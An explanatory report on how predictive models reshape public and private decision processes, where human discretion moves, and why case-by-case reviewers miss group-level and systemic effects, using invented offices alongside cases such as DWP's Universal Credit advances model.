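# Where people decide when predictive models are built into decision processes

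## How a predictive model enters a decision process

A predictive model is a statistical tool that uses recorded data to estimate an unknown fact or future event about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay, a defendant will miss a court date, or a benefit claim is fraudulent. Courts, benefit offices, hospitals, employers and lenders now use these models in procedures that used to rely on staff judgement. The model is usually only one part of a decision process, which is the whole sequence of human and automated steps that leads to an outcome for a person. People still make decisions at several points in that sequence, some of them long before anyone applies.

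Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that adding a model to an intake procedure changes policy because it alters which people staff look at and what staff then do. They distinguish between the prediction, the decision someone makes with it, and what happens to the person afterwards. A good prediction can leave the outcome unchanged. For example, Wisconsin schools use a model to warn staff which pupils may drop out, but an observational study they cite suggested that this had weak or no effects on the pupils' success.

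When an organisation builds a predictive model into a decision process, one question is where people exercise judgement once the model takes over part of the work. Another is whether case-by-case review, in which a person examines one file at a time before or after the model's output takes effect, allows that person to notice group-level and systemic effects, which no single file contains. A group-level effect is a difference in treatment or error between groups that shows only when someone counts many cases together. A systemic effect is a property of the whole arrangement, such as an error that repeats in every file of a certain type, a feedback loop, or the same refusal by many organisations.

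### One office, before and after

A hypothetical benefit office pays a one-off grant to households behind on their rent. It receives 1,000 applications a month, split evenly among ten caseworkers. They read each applicant's payslips, tenancy agreement and letter, then pay, refuse or ask for more documents. The rules set an income limit and require that the household was not at fault for the arrears, so a caseworker has to judge whether a badly timed resignation counts as fault.

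Discretion is the freedom of an official or employee to choose among permitted outcomes. It can make decisions inconsistent, since two caseworkers may read the same letter differently, but it also lets staff consider facts that nobody foresaw. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of an automated assessment for state-funded care with a field for foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. A human reading the whole file would have seen the problem with that answer, but the software had no place to record it.

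Now the office buys a model. Developers fit it to three years of past files, and it gives each new application a score, the number or category that a predictive model assigns to one case. Here the score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher number means a higher estimated chance that the application contains false statements. Managers set a threshold, the score at which the treatment of a case changes, at 60. In a typical month, 880 applications fall below 60 and the software pays them the same day. The other 120 go to three caseworkers, 40 files each, and the remaining seven caseworkers move to other work. The eligibility rules have not changed, but no one reads the letters from those 880 households, so no one considers the question of fault in their cases.

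Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made a comparable change on a far larger scale. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask DWP for an advance before their first payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, every claimant previously had to attend an appointment where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. The barristers' magazine Counsel reports that since around 2022 a model has given each claimant a risk score, and staff review the claimants above a threshold. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

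### The points at which people decide

A decision point is a step where a person, or a rule a person wrote, can send a case one way or another. Before the invented office adopted the model, caseworkers made nearly all of its decisions at their desks. With the model, the process has nine decision points, in this order.

| | Decision point | Who usually holds it | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
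| 1 | What the model predicts | Senior managers, with developers or a vendor | Everyone |
| 2 | Which data the model uses | Developers, with legal advisers | Everyone |
| 3 | Where the threshold lies | Managers | Everyone |
| 4 | What staff must do with a score | Managers and policy staff | Everyone |
| 5 | Which files a person opens | Software applying the threshold, or staff picking from a list | One person at a time, under a rule for everyone |
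| 6 | The decision on the file | A caseworker | One person |
| 7 | Review of overrides | A supervisor | One person |
| 8 | Appeal | An appeals officer, tribunal or court | One person, if that person complains |
| 9 | Monitoring of totals | Analysts, auditors, regulators | Everyone |

Choosing what the model predicts is closer to stating an aim than to settling a technical matter. The office wants to find dishonest applications, but it has records only of past caseworkers' refusals, so the developers train the model to predict those. The textbook chapter calls this a "target of convenience", meaning one for which data are already available. If past caseworkers were quick to refuse a certain sort of applicant, the model will reproduce the habit. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares aim and target in eight real systems and finds that the two differ in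 ordinary ways. Navigate, a product for spotting students likely to drop out, predicts enrolment until the next autumn at some schools and graduation within four years at others. Velogica, a life-insurance tool, predicts death or the lapse of a policy, though a lapse is a commercial event that may have nothing to do with anyone's health.

The office's developers next choose the data. They leave out ethnicity, as most would, but keep the postcode. In a segregated town, a postcode can act as a proxy, a neutral-looking variable closely correlated with a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Data can also come from places unlike those where the model is used. The Public Safety Assessment, which scores US defendants before trial, was built on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that violent reoffending in some jurisdictions using it was less than a tenth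 as common as in those data, so its thresholds led to over-detention there.

A threshold sets how many mistakes of each kind an organisation will accept. At 60, the office's caseworkers read 120 files and refuse 30 of them. Suppose that at 40 they would read 300 and refuse 40. The lower threshold would lead to ten more refusals, but 170 more households would wait for money they then receive. The model cannot calculate whether that is a good exchange. In the invented office, staffing determined the threshold, because three caseworkers can read only 120 files. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), a paper on how people can challenge automated decisions, uses the term "inductive risk" for the chance of error that a decision-maker accepts in this way. Even when a decision stays within the chosen risk, people can object that the risk was too high, for instance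 when a school's threshold for detecting cheats produces too many false accusations. A weak model makes many mistakes at any threshold. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, which missed 67% of the patients who had the condition while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

How a score affects an applicant depends on what managers tell staff to do with it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch describes British councils that use a risk score to set how much proof claimants must provide before a decision is made. Claimants with low scores may be asked for copies of documents, while those with higher scores must provide originals and may also receive a telephone call or a home visit.

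The cutoff then determines almost mechanically which files a person opens, and these can be a small share of the total. Wang and colleagues quote Velogica's claim that human underwriters handle less than 5% of applications, and the lender Upstart's claim that more than 75% of its loan decisions are fully automated. An organisation can reduce the cutoff's influence by adding files at random. DWP mixes control cases with the high-risk ones, and the employee who receives a file sees no score and does not know that it came from the model.

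DWP gives human bias as its reason for this concealment. A well-known form of that bias is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the invented office, by contrast, caseworkers see the score, and above 85 the screen also recommends refusal. A caseworker who pays such an applicant anyway has made an override, a person's decision to depart from the model's output or recommendation. Staff do not always defer to a model. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

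Whether people override a recommendation also depends on who reviews the override afterwards. In the office, a supervisor reads every override and asks for written reasons, while a refusal that follows the recommendation needs none, so agreeing is less work than disagreeing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, describes a harsher case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job service used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers had the authority to change a category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

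Appeals help only the people who complain, and they come late. In the invented office, a refused applicant can go to a tribunal, which will consider whether the refusal was right. A household that got its grant after a three-week wait has no decision to appeal against, even though its score caused the wait. DWP likewise attaches the right of appeal to the payment decision and has no separate procedure for the model. A weak appeal system can have serious consequences. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch fraud-detection system, introduced in 2013, that led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, many based on incorrect data that the parents could not correct.

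After a model goes live, people look at everyone at once only when they monitor totals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "real-time oversight", in which a person corrects a single output before it does harm, from "systemic oversight", in which developers or designers watch aggregate data over days or weeks and then retrain the model or change the task. It treats fairness between groups as part of systemic oversight. Monitoring can change how later cases are decided, but it comes too late for the cases already counted.

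### Counting a month of files

An analyst at the invented office takes one month's 1,000 applications and divides them by ethnicity. The majority group made 800 applications, and the model flagged 80 of them. The minority group made 200, and the model flagged 40. A selection rate is the share of a group that is chosen, flagged or refused at a given step:

- majority group: 80 ÷ 800 = 10%
- minority group: 40 ÷ 200 = 20%

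The disparate impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the reference group's, here the majority's. It is 20% ÷ 10% = 2.0, so minority applicants were twice as likely to have their grant held up for a check. None of the three caseworkers could have worked this out from the 40 flagged files each had, because the selection rates also depend on the 880 files that nobody opened.

The threshold for a worrying ratio is a matter of convention. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) contains the "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the federal employment commission approved a final rule in December 2026 to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule. DWP still uses a version of it and calls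 any ratio outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 "notable". The result depends heavily on which event the analyst counts. For the same month at the invented office, counting flags gives a ratio of 2.0, far outside the range, while counting applications that went through unchecked gives 80% ÷ 90% = 0.89, which is inside it.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counted referrals from April 2024 to March 2025 and found that the model was 2.27 times as likely to refer a non-UK national as a UK national. Once referred, the two groups were refused advances at nearly the same rate, a ratio of 0.97. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. DWP could not test for differences by ethnicity because too few of the referred claimants had answered the optional equality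 questions.

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. It reasoned in part that a person always reviews the evidence and decides. That review can prevent a mistaken refusal, but it cannot undo the referral, which has already happened when the employee opens the file. By DWP's figures, though, the harm from a mistaken referral was modest, a median delay of one day. The test is also partly circular, because DWP counts a referral as correct when its own staff refuse the payment.

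In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, closed an inquiry into the same model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records the IMA's assurance, after a site visit and a look at classified material, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The retraining may have happened between the two documents, so they may describe different versions. If nationality was already absent in 2024–25, the 2.27 must have come from other inputs that differ between the two groups.

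Selection rates will not show every systemic effect. After the change, the invented office finds false statements only in files that someone reads. If next year's model is trained on this year's findings, its training data will cover 120 examined files a month and none of the other 880. A kind of false statement that scores low will then keep scoring low. Reading a random sample of low-scoring files breaks this feedback loop, and DWP has its staff do so partly to count the frauds the model misses. Sampling within one office won't reveal the effects of several offices sharing a model. If three neighbouring towns buy the same one, a household that moves between them may get the same high score each time, and each office will have a record only of its own decision.

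## How discretion moves from front-line staff to system designers

In the invented benefit office, caseworkers lost most of their decisions to the model, while managers and developers gained influence. Scholars of public administration described shifts like this long before predictive models became common. They disagree about how much discretion front-line staff lose and who gains it.

### Officials who make policy at their desks

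In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969) called these front-line staff street-level bureaucrats. They are public employees, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. Lipsky's 1980 book argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

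The argument starts from working conditions. Demand for a public service has no natural limit, so extra money tends to bring in more people rather than give each of them more time. Goals are vague or conflicting. Officials with large caseloads have to decide quickly on little information, so they develop shortcuts, such as sorting people into familiar types. Managers often tolerate the shortcuts because the work gets done. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion* (2004), Evans and Harris find three sources of discretion in Lipsky's book: people's needs vary too much for a standard response, unclear policy forces staff to decide what it means, and staff can evade supervision, for instance by controlling what managers hear about their work.

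Before the invented office had a model, a caseworker might have decided that giving up a job to nurse a parent was not the applicant's fault. If most of the ten caseworkers decided the same way, the office had an unwritten policy on carers. Lipsky warns in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that the cumulative effect of such routines can redirect policy and undermine even-handed treatment. So group-level effects already existed when people decided every case, and even then, a caseworker reading one file at a time was badly placed to see them. Evans argues in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* that front-line staff may also use their discretion to bridge gaps in implementation that senior managers have created.

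### From street level to screen level to system level

Lipsky held that street-level work requires "judgement that cannot be programmed" (quoted in Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022, *Can Robots Understand Welfare?*, a study of Australian job services). Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, reached a different conclusion about agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. They describe three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, case managers decide and computers at most store the data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff work through electronic forms and decision trees that leave them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and discretion lies with the people who design it.

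The main example is the Dutch system of student grants. Officials once judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. Some gave women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department, after seeing a student arrive by car, concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

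The agency installed its first computers in the mid-1960s to store information and print decisions. Printing from templates required standard categories of decision, standard assessments behind them, and standard data for those assessments. By the early 1980s officials were mostly pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in data from forms replaced the officials who had awarded grants. A person decided a case only if the student formally objected. From about 1996 the agency began to do without the clerks as well, because students entered their own data and the system drew on tax and municipal records.

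Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency's computers issue a fixed fine. The new law stopped prosecutors from reducing a fine when a driver showed that a road sign had been missing.

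Bovens and Zouridis argue that this discretion moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. Someone has to define the vague terms in a statute before a computer can apply them. For example, the designers of the student-grant software built in a reading of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court rejected. A designer's misreading affects every student to whom the rule applies, not just those whose files a single caseworker handles.

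One benefit of the change was that the software could not take account of who had come by car, as an official looking out of the window could. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when expert systems fully supported them. The same research found that most errors occurred when civil servants relied too heavily on software that gave incomplete support. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level stage may be the worst of the three constitutionally. A person is still formally responsible at that stage, but may do little more than approve what the software proposes.

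### Limits and additions from the same authors

The 2002 article was about routine, formal transactions and excluded teachers, health workers and judges. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) similarly make no claims about police, social work, schools or courts, although they see some of the same trends there.

People still decide some cases at the mass-processing agencies. In 2014, software decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit cases. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged them as possible fraud or because they involved another country and the database lacked the necessary information. Software also processed about 90% of the 11 million income-tax returns filed each year, leaving roughly 1.1 million for officials. Those officials have discretion over the returns they receive, but other people write the fraud-risk rules that determine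 which returns reach them. The researchers Reuben Binns and Michael Veale have examined which step legally counts as "the decision".

Zouridis and colleagues also found discretion in jobs that the 2002 article did not cover. Data analysts look for patterns in an agency's records and suggest which groups to check or leave alone. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small team of developers proposes new applications. Managers approve each proposal, so the team has no formal authority, but in practice it steers much of what the agency builds. These findings bear more directly on predictive models than the 2002 examples do, because analysts who build a fraud model choose patterns that no legislature has written down, whereas the student-grant software applied a statute, however imperfectly.

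Linked systems also spread errors. The Dutch tax authority's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to decide means-tested benefits. Zouridis and colleagues report that staff sometimes could not delete a coded decision they had withdrawn, only attach a note saying it was wrong. Even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the administrative process around them. An official at any one agency would see an income figure and have little reason to question how it was produced.

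According to Considine and colleagues, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared benefit payments with tax records by averaging a person's annual earnings, then issued debt notices without human oversight. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned 500 dollars a week all year, including the weeks when they were entitled to benefits. Averaging was a designer's choice, and it had a predictable effect on everyone whose work was irregular. Claimants got few details of the calculation and had to produce their own evidence to dispute it.

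### Rules can leave room for judgement

Evans and Harris were responding to writers who thought that managers had taken control of British social work. David Howe, for example, argued in 1991 that others now determined everything in the job except matters of style. Evans and Harris reply that more rules can create more discretion, because somebody has to choose which rule applies. For example, if a person with mental health problems refuses to enter hospital, a social worker can see this as a refusal of necessary treatment, which would point to the Mental Health Act, or as a criticism of the hospital and a request for help at home, which would point to community care law.

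Evans and Harris use the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of discretion to the hole in a doughnut, an open area that exists only because of the restrictions around it. On this view, discretion comes in degrees. An official may have to interpret a standard, may have the final say within the rules, or may set the standard as well. Evans and Harris don't assume that more discretion is better, since it can allow professionals to abuse their power, or politicians to shift responsibility onto those professionals.

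The evidence they cite is suggestive but limited. One study of three social work teams in a single local authority found no common approach to deciding who could have an assessment, despite central and local guidance. Another found that social workers applied priority systems inconsistently. Neither study concerned a predictive model. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, which draws mainly on research about teachers and social workers, offers partly contrary evidence. It separates discretion over rules, tasks and values, and finds that professionals' capacity to make rules has become much less influential.

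Much of the apparent conflict with Bovens and Zouridis arises because the two accounts concern different workplaces. A speeding fine can follow from a camera reading, while a social worker has to find out what is wrong before any rule applies. The accounts conflict mainly over jobs in between, where an employee has both a score and a file to interpret, as the three caseworkers left in the invented office do.

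### Resistance and less visible discretion

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin observed the use of predictive algorithms in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court in the United States. Police and legal professionals resented the algorithms because they feared losing skills and coming under closer surveillance by managers. They resisted by stalling and by obscuring data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the technology moves discretion to less visible, and therefore less accountable, parts of the organisation.

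This differs from the claim that designers gain the discretion that front-line staff lose, because a police officer or court employee may still influence the outcome through a step that nobody records as a decision. Brayne's separate fieldwork on the Los Angeles police, from 2013 to 2018, also found choices at every stage. The Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020) quotes Brayne describing the "whole chain" of technology use as "mired in discretionary choices". Fieldwork like this is good evidence of how people get around a system, but it can't establish how common the practice is elsewhere or whether it leads to different outcomes for different groups.

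Some of the displaced work goes to people outside the organisation. In *Bureaucracy*, Raso and Adelmant give the example of Universal Credit, where claimants fill in and update online forms, employers report wages, and software calculates the payment from both. An employer's mistake can lead to a claimant's benefit being suspended, though the employer has no role in deciding the claim. Raso and Adelmant also point out that automatic benefit decisions depend on how caseworkers characterised the applicant when they entered the data. Work instructions may also contain discretion, as in Dutch checks on student grants.

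### Unfamiliar cases

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* describes how officials adapt general policy to people policymakers did not have in mind. In *Street–Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) compare these officials with software that does the same job. They argue that an official who meets an unfamiliar case can reconsider what the rule is for and adjust it before deciding, while a trained algorithm applies the decision boundary it already has, sometimes with high confidence. Developers can correct the algorithm only after it has produced a wrong result.

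After mothers protested in 2008, Facebook changed its nudity rules to allow photographs of breastfeeding. Its moderators then had to decide whether a picture still counted if the baby was not feeding, or if the person at the breast was an adult. They debated the purpose of the rule and redrew it. YouTube's software, by contrast, removed advertising from videos with words such as "transgender" in the title because it classed them as sexual. When creators deleted the word and changed nothing else, the videos could earn money again. Each creator saw a decision about their own video, and they noticed the pattern only when they compared cases.

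More training data may not solve this. Alkhatib and Bernstein note that some combinations of characteristics are so rare that a dataset ten or a hundred times larger might contain only one more example. They recommend better appeals, including showing people the cases the system treated as similar to theirs, so that they can explain how their own case differs. But their comparison is generous to human officials. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that officials can also dismiss an unusual case out of habit or prejudice. They also leave largely open what happens when an official and an algorithm handle the same case.

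In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (2020), Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues expect that as rules and software take over the predictable steps, discretion shifts to the steps where uncertainty remains. They draw on Michel Crozier, a sociologist who studied French organisations in the 1960s. In one industrial monopoly he studied, strict rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained power over when work resumed.

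They apply the idea to other people's earlier research. In American criminal courts, judges could ignore or criticise risk predictions because legal tradition had not settled how much weight to give them. In Los Angeles, an automated system ranked homeless people for housing from their answers to a survey. The survey left room for judgement that the ranking did not. Agencies recorded answers differently, and some workers were influenced by an applicant's attitude or by their own ideas of how the system should work. An official looking at the scores in the final ranking would not have seen these differences.

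Pääkkönen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so they are not an independent test. The theory also risks being circular, because an observer who finds discretion at a step can always say afterwards that the step was uncertain. To test the theory, researchers would have to identify the uncertain steps before looking for discretion, for example by listing the questions the written instructions don't answer.

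### When a language model writes the summary

The software in these accounts mostly produces a score, a category or an amount of money. A language model can also write the text that a person bases a decision on. Suppose the invented office uses one to shorten each of its 120 flagged files from 30 pages to one. An applicant explains in a letter that they left work to care for a dying parent, and the summary reads "resigned in March". That is true, but a caseworker who reads only the summary will probably conclude that the applicant was at fault.

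The summary would add a decision point before the caseworker's own, and it would be easy to overlook because the summary need not contain a recommendation. A caseworker can override a recommended refusal, but can't consider a reason for resigning that they never learn about. On Bovens and Zouridis's account, whoever wrote the instructions for the summaries would hold much of the discretion. For example, an instruction to list "employment dates and income" would leave reasons for resigning out of every summary.

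Alkhatib and Bernstein's argument applies less well to a language model, which can take account of an unusual explanation in a letter before it produces its summary, without anyone retraining it. A reviewer can't tell from one summary whether the model does this reliably. To find out, the office would need to compare many summaries with the full files. It could also run each file twice, changing only the applicant's sex or nationality, and count how often a relevant fact disappears from the summary.

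### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts lead to different expectations about what an organisation's records would contain.

| Account | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsky | Staff develop unwritten patterns of decision, especially when caseloads rise | Outcomes follow written policy however busy staff are |
| Bovens and Zouridis | Outcomes shift when designers change the software, and vary little between employees | Similar cases end differently depending on who handles them |
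| Evans and Harris | Employees interpret the same detailed rules in different ways | Outcomes are uniform even where rules need interpretation |
| Brayne and Christin | Staff follow the model on paper but affect results through delay or the data they record | Data entry and timing are as uniform as the formal decisions |
| Alkhatib and Bernstein | Errors are concentrated in rare kinds of case and recur until developers intervene | The model handles rare cases as well as common ones |
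| Pääkkönen and colleagues | Differences between employees are largest at steps that the instructions leave unclear | Differences are just as large at steps with clear instructions |

More than one account can be right about the same office. Suppose the invented office distributes its flagged files at random, and the three caseworkers, with 40 applicants each, refuse 5, 10 and 15 of them (12.5%, 25% and 37.5%). If differences this large persist for several months, the caseworkers still have considerable discretion over the files they receive. But the developers and managers could have more influence overall, because their choices determined which files reached a caseworker.

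The caseworkers may still have discretion even if their refusal rates are equal. If they also enter the data the model uses, they may affect the score before anyone makes a formal decision. Pääkkönen and colleagues suggest recording who entered the data, so that analysts can check for systematic differences between employees. Without that record, an analyst could mistake a difference in how two employees fill in a form for a difference between the applicants.

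## What a reviewer of single cases can and cannot see

Measuring how much discretion the caseworkers in the invented office have requires counting outcomes over many files, as does measuring group-level effects. A caseworker can judge whether one refusal was right, but the file does not contain the refusal rate of the applicant's group, and a single caseload is usually too small to estimate it.

### A gap too small for one caseload

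A second invented agency, larger than the benefit office, has twenty reviewers. It refuses 10% of applications from the majority group and 15% from a minority group, which submits a fifth of all applications. The minority group's refusal rate is 1.5 times the majority's, well outside the range that DWP treats as unremarkable. An analyst needs a large enough sample to show with a statistical test that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

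The usual choice is a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the agency treated both groups alike, this test would still raise a false alarm in one sample out of twenty. Analysts also tend to ask for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real gap of the expected size in four samples out of five. A standard approximation for the number of files is:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/s₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/s₂] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

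Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and s₁ and s₂ are the groups' shares of all files. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. For this agency:

N = 7.84 × [0.09/0.8 + 0.1275/0.2] ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 2,350

The minority group's small share of applications accounts for much of this total. If the two groups were the same size, about 1,360 files would be enough. If the minority's share were only 5%, the analyst would need about 8,300.

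Suppose the agency receives 2,350 applications in a month and distributes them at random among its reviewers. Each reviewer gets about 118 files, of which about 24 come from minority applicants. At a 15% refusal rate, the reviewer refuses an average of 3.6 of those 24, compared with 2.4 at the majority's rate. The disparity therefore adds about one refusal a month to each reviewer's caseload.

A reviewer who kept a perfect tally of their own files and ran the test on it would have roughly a one in ten chance of a significant result. Even that result would be weak evidence, because it would appear one time in twenty under equal treatment. About 28% of the reviewers would refuse two or fewer of their 24 minority applicants and have no reason to suspect anything. Across all twenty caseloads, however, the agency refuses about 70 of 470 minority applicants, compared with the 47 it would refuse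 at the majority's rate.

One reviewer working alone could collect as many files in twenty months. They would have to record every applicant's group and outcome, and the rules would have to stay the same throughout. A significant gap between the two groups' outcomes would still not prove unfair treatment, because their applications might differ in ways that matter.

### Files that nobody opens

When a model selects the files, reading more of them may not help, because the reviewer never sees the files needed for comparison. Suppose the benefit office in the example raises its threshold, so the model flags 60 of the month's 1,000 applications instead of 120. One caseworker reads all 60 and clears half of the flagged applicants in each group.

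| | Majority | Minority | Minority rate ÷ majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 800 | 200 | |
| Flagged by the model | 40 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 2.0 |
| Cleared by the caseworker | 20 | 10 | |
| Refused by the caseworker | 20 (2.5%) | 10 (5%) | 2.0 |

The caseworker again cannot calculate the selection rates, because they see only the 60 flagged files. Their own decisions are even-handed, yet minority applicants are still twice as likely to be refused in the end. To equalize the final refusal rates, the caseworker would have had to clear 15 of the 20 minority applicants and 20 of the 40 majority applicants. Nothing in the files would lead them to do that unless the model's flags were wrong more often for the minority. DWP's figures on nationality show the same pattern, with very unequal referral rates and nearly equal refusal rates after referral.

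A reviewer may even conclude the opposite of what is happening from the numbers they see. In *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, Hsee and Li (2022) found that people who judge discrimination overlook information they could infer but have not been given. They also expect the groups in the figures they see to be equal in size. These findings held among Americans, Asians and Europeans, and for gender, race and political orientation. A caseworker with twice as many majority files as minority files might therefore suspect that the model disadvantages the majority.

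*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) proposes conditional demographic disparity as a measure for European discrimination cases. It compares a group's share of the people who got the bad outcome with its share of those who got the good one, then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as income. At the invented office, before accounting for income, minority applicants make up 33% of the flagged files and 19% of the others. The comparison needs both figures, but the caseworker can work out only the first.

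Reviewers also know how often a flag turns out to be justified, and might use that to test the model. If flags on minority applicants led to refusal less often than flags on other applicants, the model would seem to be flagging minority applicants on weaker evidence. Researchers call this an outcome test, and it can mislead. Suppose police search everyone whose chance of carrying drugs is above 20%. In one group, half of the people searched have a 30% chance and half have a 90% chance, so 60% of searches find drugs. In another group, everyone searched has a 30% chance, so 30% of searches find drugs. The rates differ even though the police applied the same 20% threshold to both groups.

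Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, ran the standard outcome test on police stops in California. It indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large law enforcement agencies, which made them doubt the test. Their alternative suggests discrimination only when both the decision rates and the outcomes differ between groups. Using it, they found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities across the state. A caseworker who reads only flagged files can't apply this test, because those files show outcomes but not decision rates.

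DWP has both figures. The two-part test would flag age, where both rates differed sharply, rather than nationality, where only the referral rate did. The large gap in referral rates between nationalities might still be unlawful or undesirable, but the refusals alone don't suggest that the model referred foreign claimants on weaker evidence.

The most important thing about the unopened files is whose they are. At the benefit office, they belong to people who received their benefits, so an undetected error mainly costs the office money. In a hospital, a patient whose sepsis the model misses is harmed because no alert is sent. In hiring, recruiters often read only the applications that the software lets through, so they never see the ones it wrongly rejects. Careful reading can't correct those rejections, though it can correct a wrongful flag at the benefit office. Checking one group more heavily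 can also affect its later scores, through the feedback loop that retraining creates.

### Refusals that look sound in every file

A hypothetical lender uses a model that refuses people who have lived at their current address for less than two years, because such borrowers missed more payments in the past. A reviewer opens one refused application. The applicant moved 14 months ago, the tenancy agreement confirms it, and the model would refuse an applicant from the majority group with the same history. The reviewer has checked everything the file allows and found no mistake.

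Suppose that 30% of the lender's minority applicants have moved in the past two years, compared with 10% of its majority applicants. Under the rule, the lender refuses minority applicants three times as often, so time at an address acts as a proxy for minority status. It may also predict repayment poorly for that group. If minority tenants move often because landlords offer them short leases, recent movers may repay as reliably as other minority tenants. The lender could learn this only from the repayment records of many borrowers, and it has none for the applicants it refuses.

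An analyst with all the data can also miss the problem. If they compare only applicants with the same address history, the gap disappears, because the model treats everyone who moved recently alike. Statisticians call this included-variable bias. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) look for "unjustified" disparities instead. Their method would count a hiring process as discriminatory if it favoured one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether or not anyone intended this or considered group membership.

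American law offers a similar route through disparate impact claims. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) explains that these claims let plaintiffs focus on an entire population, which can reveal a disparity even when intention is hidden. The article also notes that the use of proxies is probably harder to observe when a committee of people decides. For example, a hiring panel that distrusts recent movers may never write the reason down.

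Coincidence can also make a file look stronger than it is. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical surveillance system that checks 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern on any one attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average and has about a 0.02% chance of matching at least 15, so a city of a million innocent people would have about 226 false alerts.

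A reviewer who opens one of these files finds 15 suspicious matches, all of them real. If the city also contained ten offenders and the system flagged every one, about 96% of the alerts would still concern innocent people. The reviewer could not tell this from the file, because that share depends on how many people and attributes the system searched.

In such a system, a moderate difference in the data an agency holds on different groups can become a very large difference in who gets a file. Pollanen's formula implies that if one group is under closer surveillance and its innocent members average 7.5 chance matches instead of five, the system will falsely flag them about 45 times as often. The mathematical model assumes that matches are independent, and a real system could behave differently.

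### The same refusal from every organisation

Kyle Behm was rejected for one job after another. He eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the case from a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that decisions can be worse overall when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than what each would otherwise use. Such sharing is common in hiring. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same résumé-screening service.

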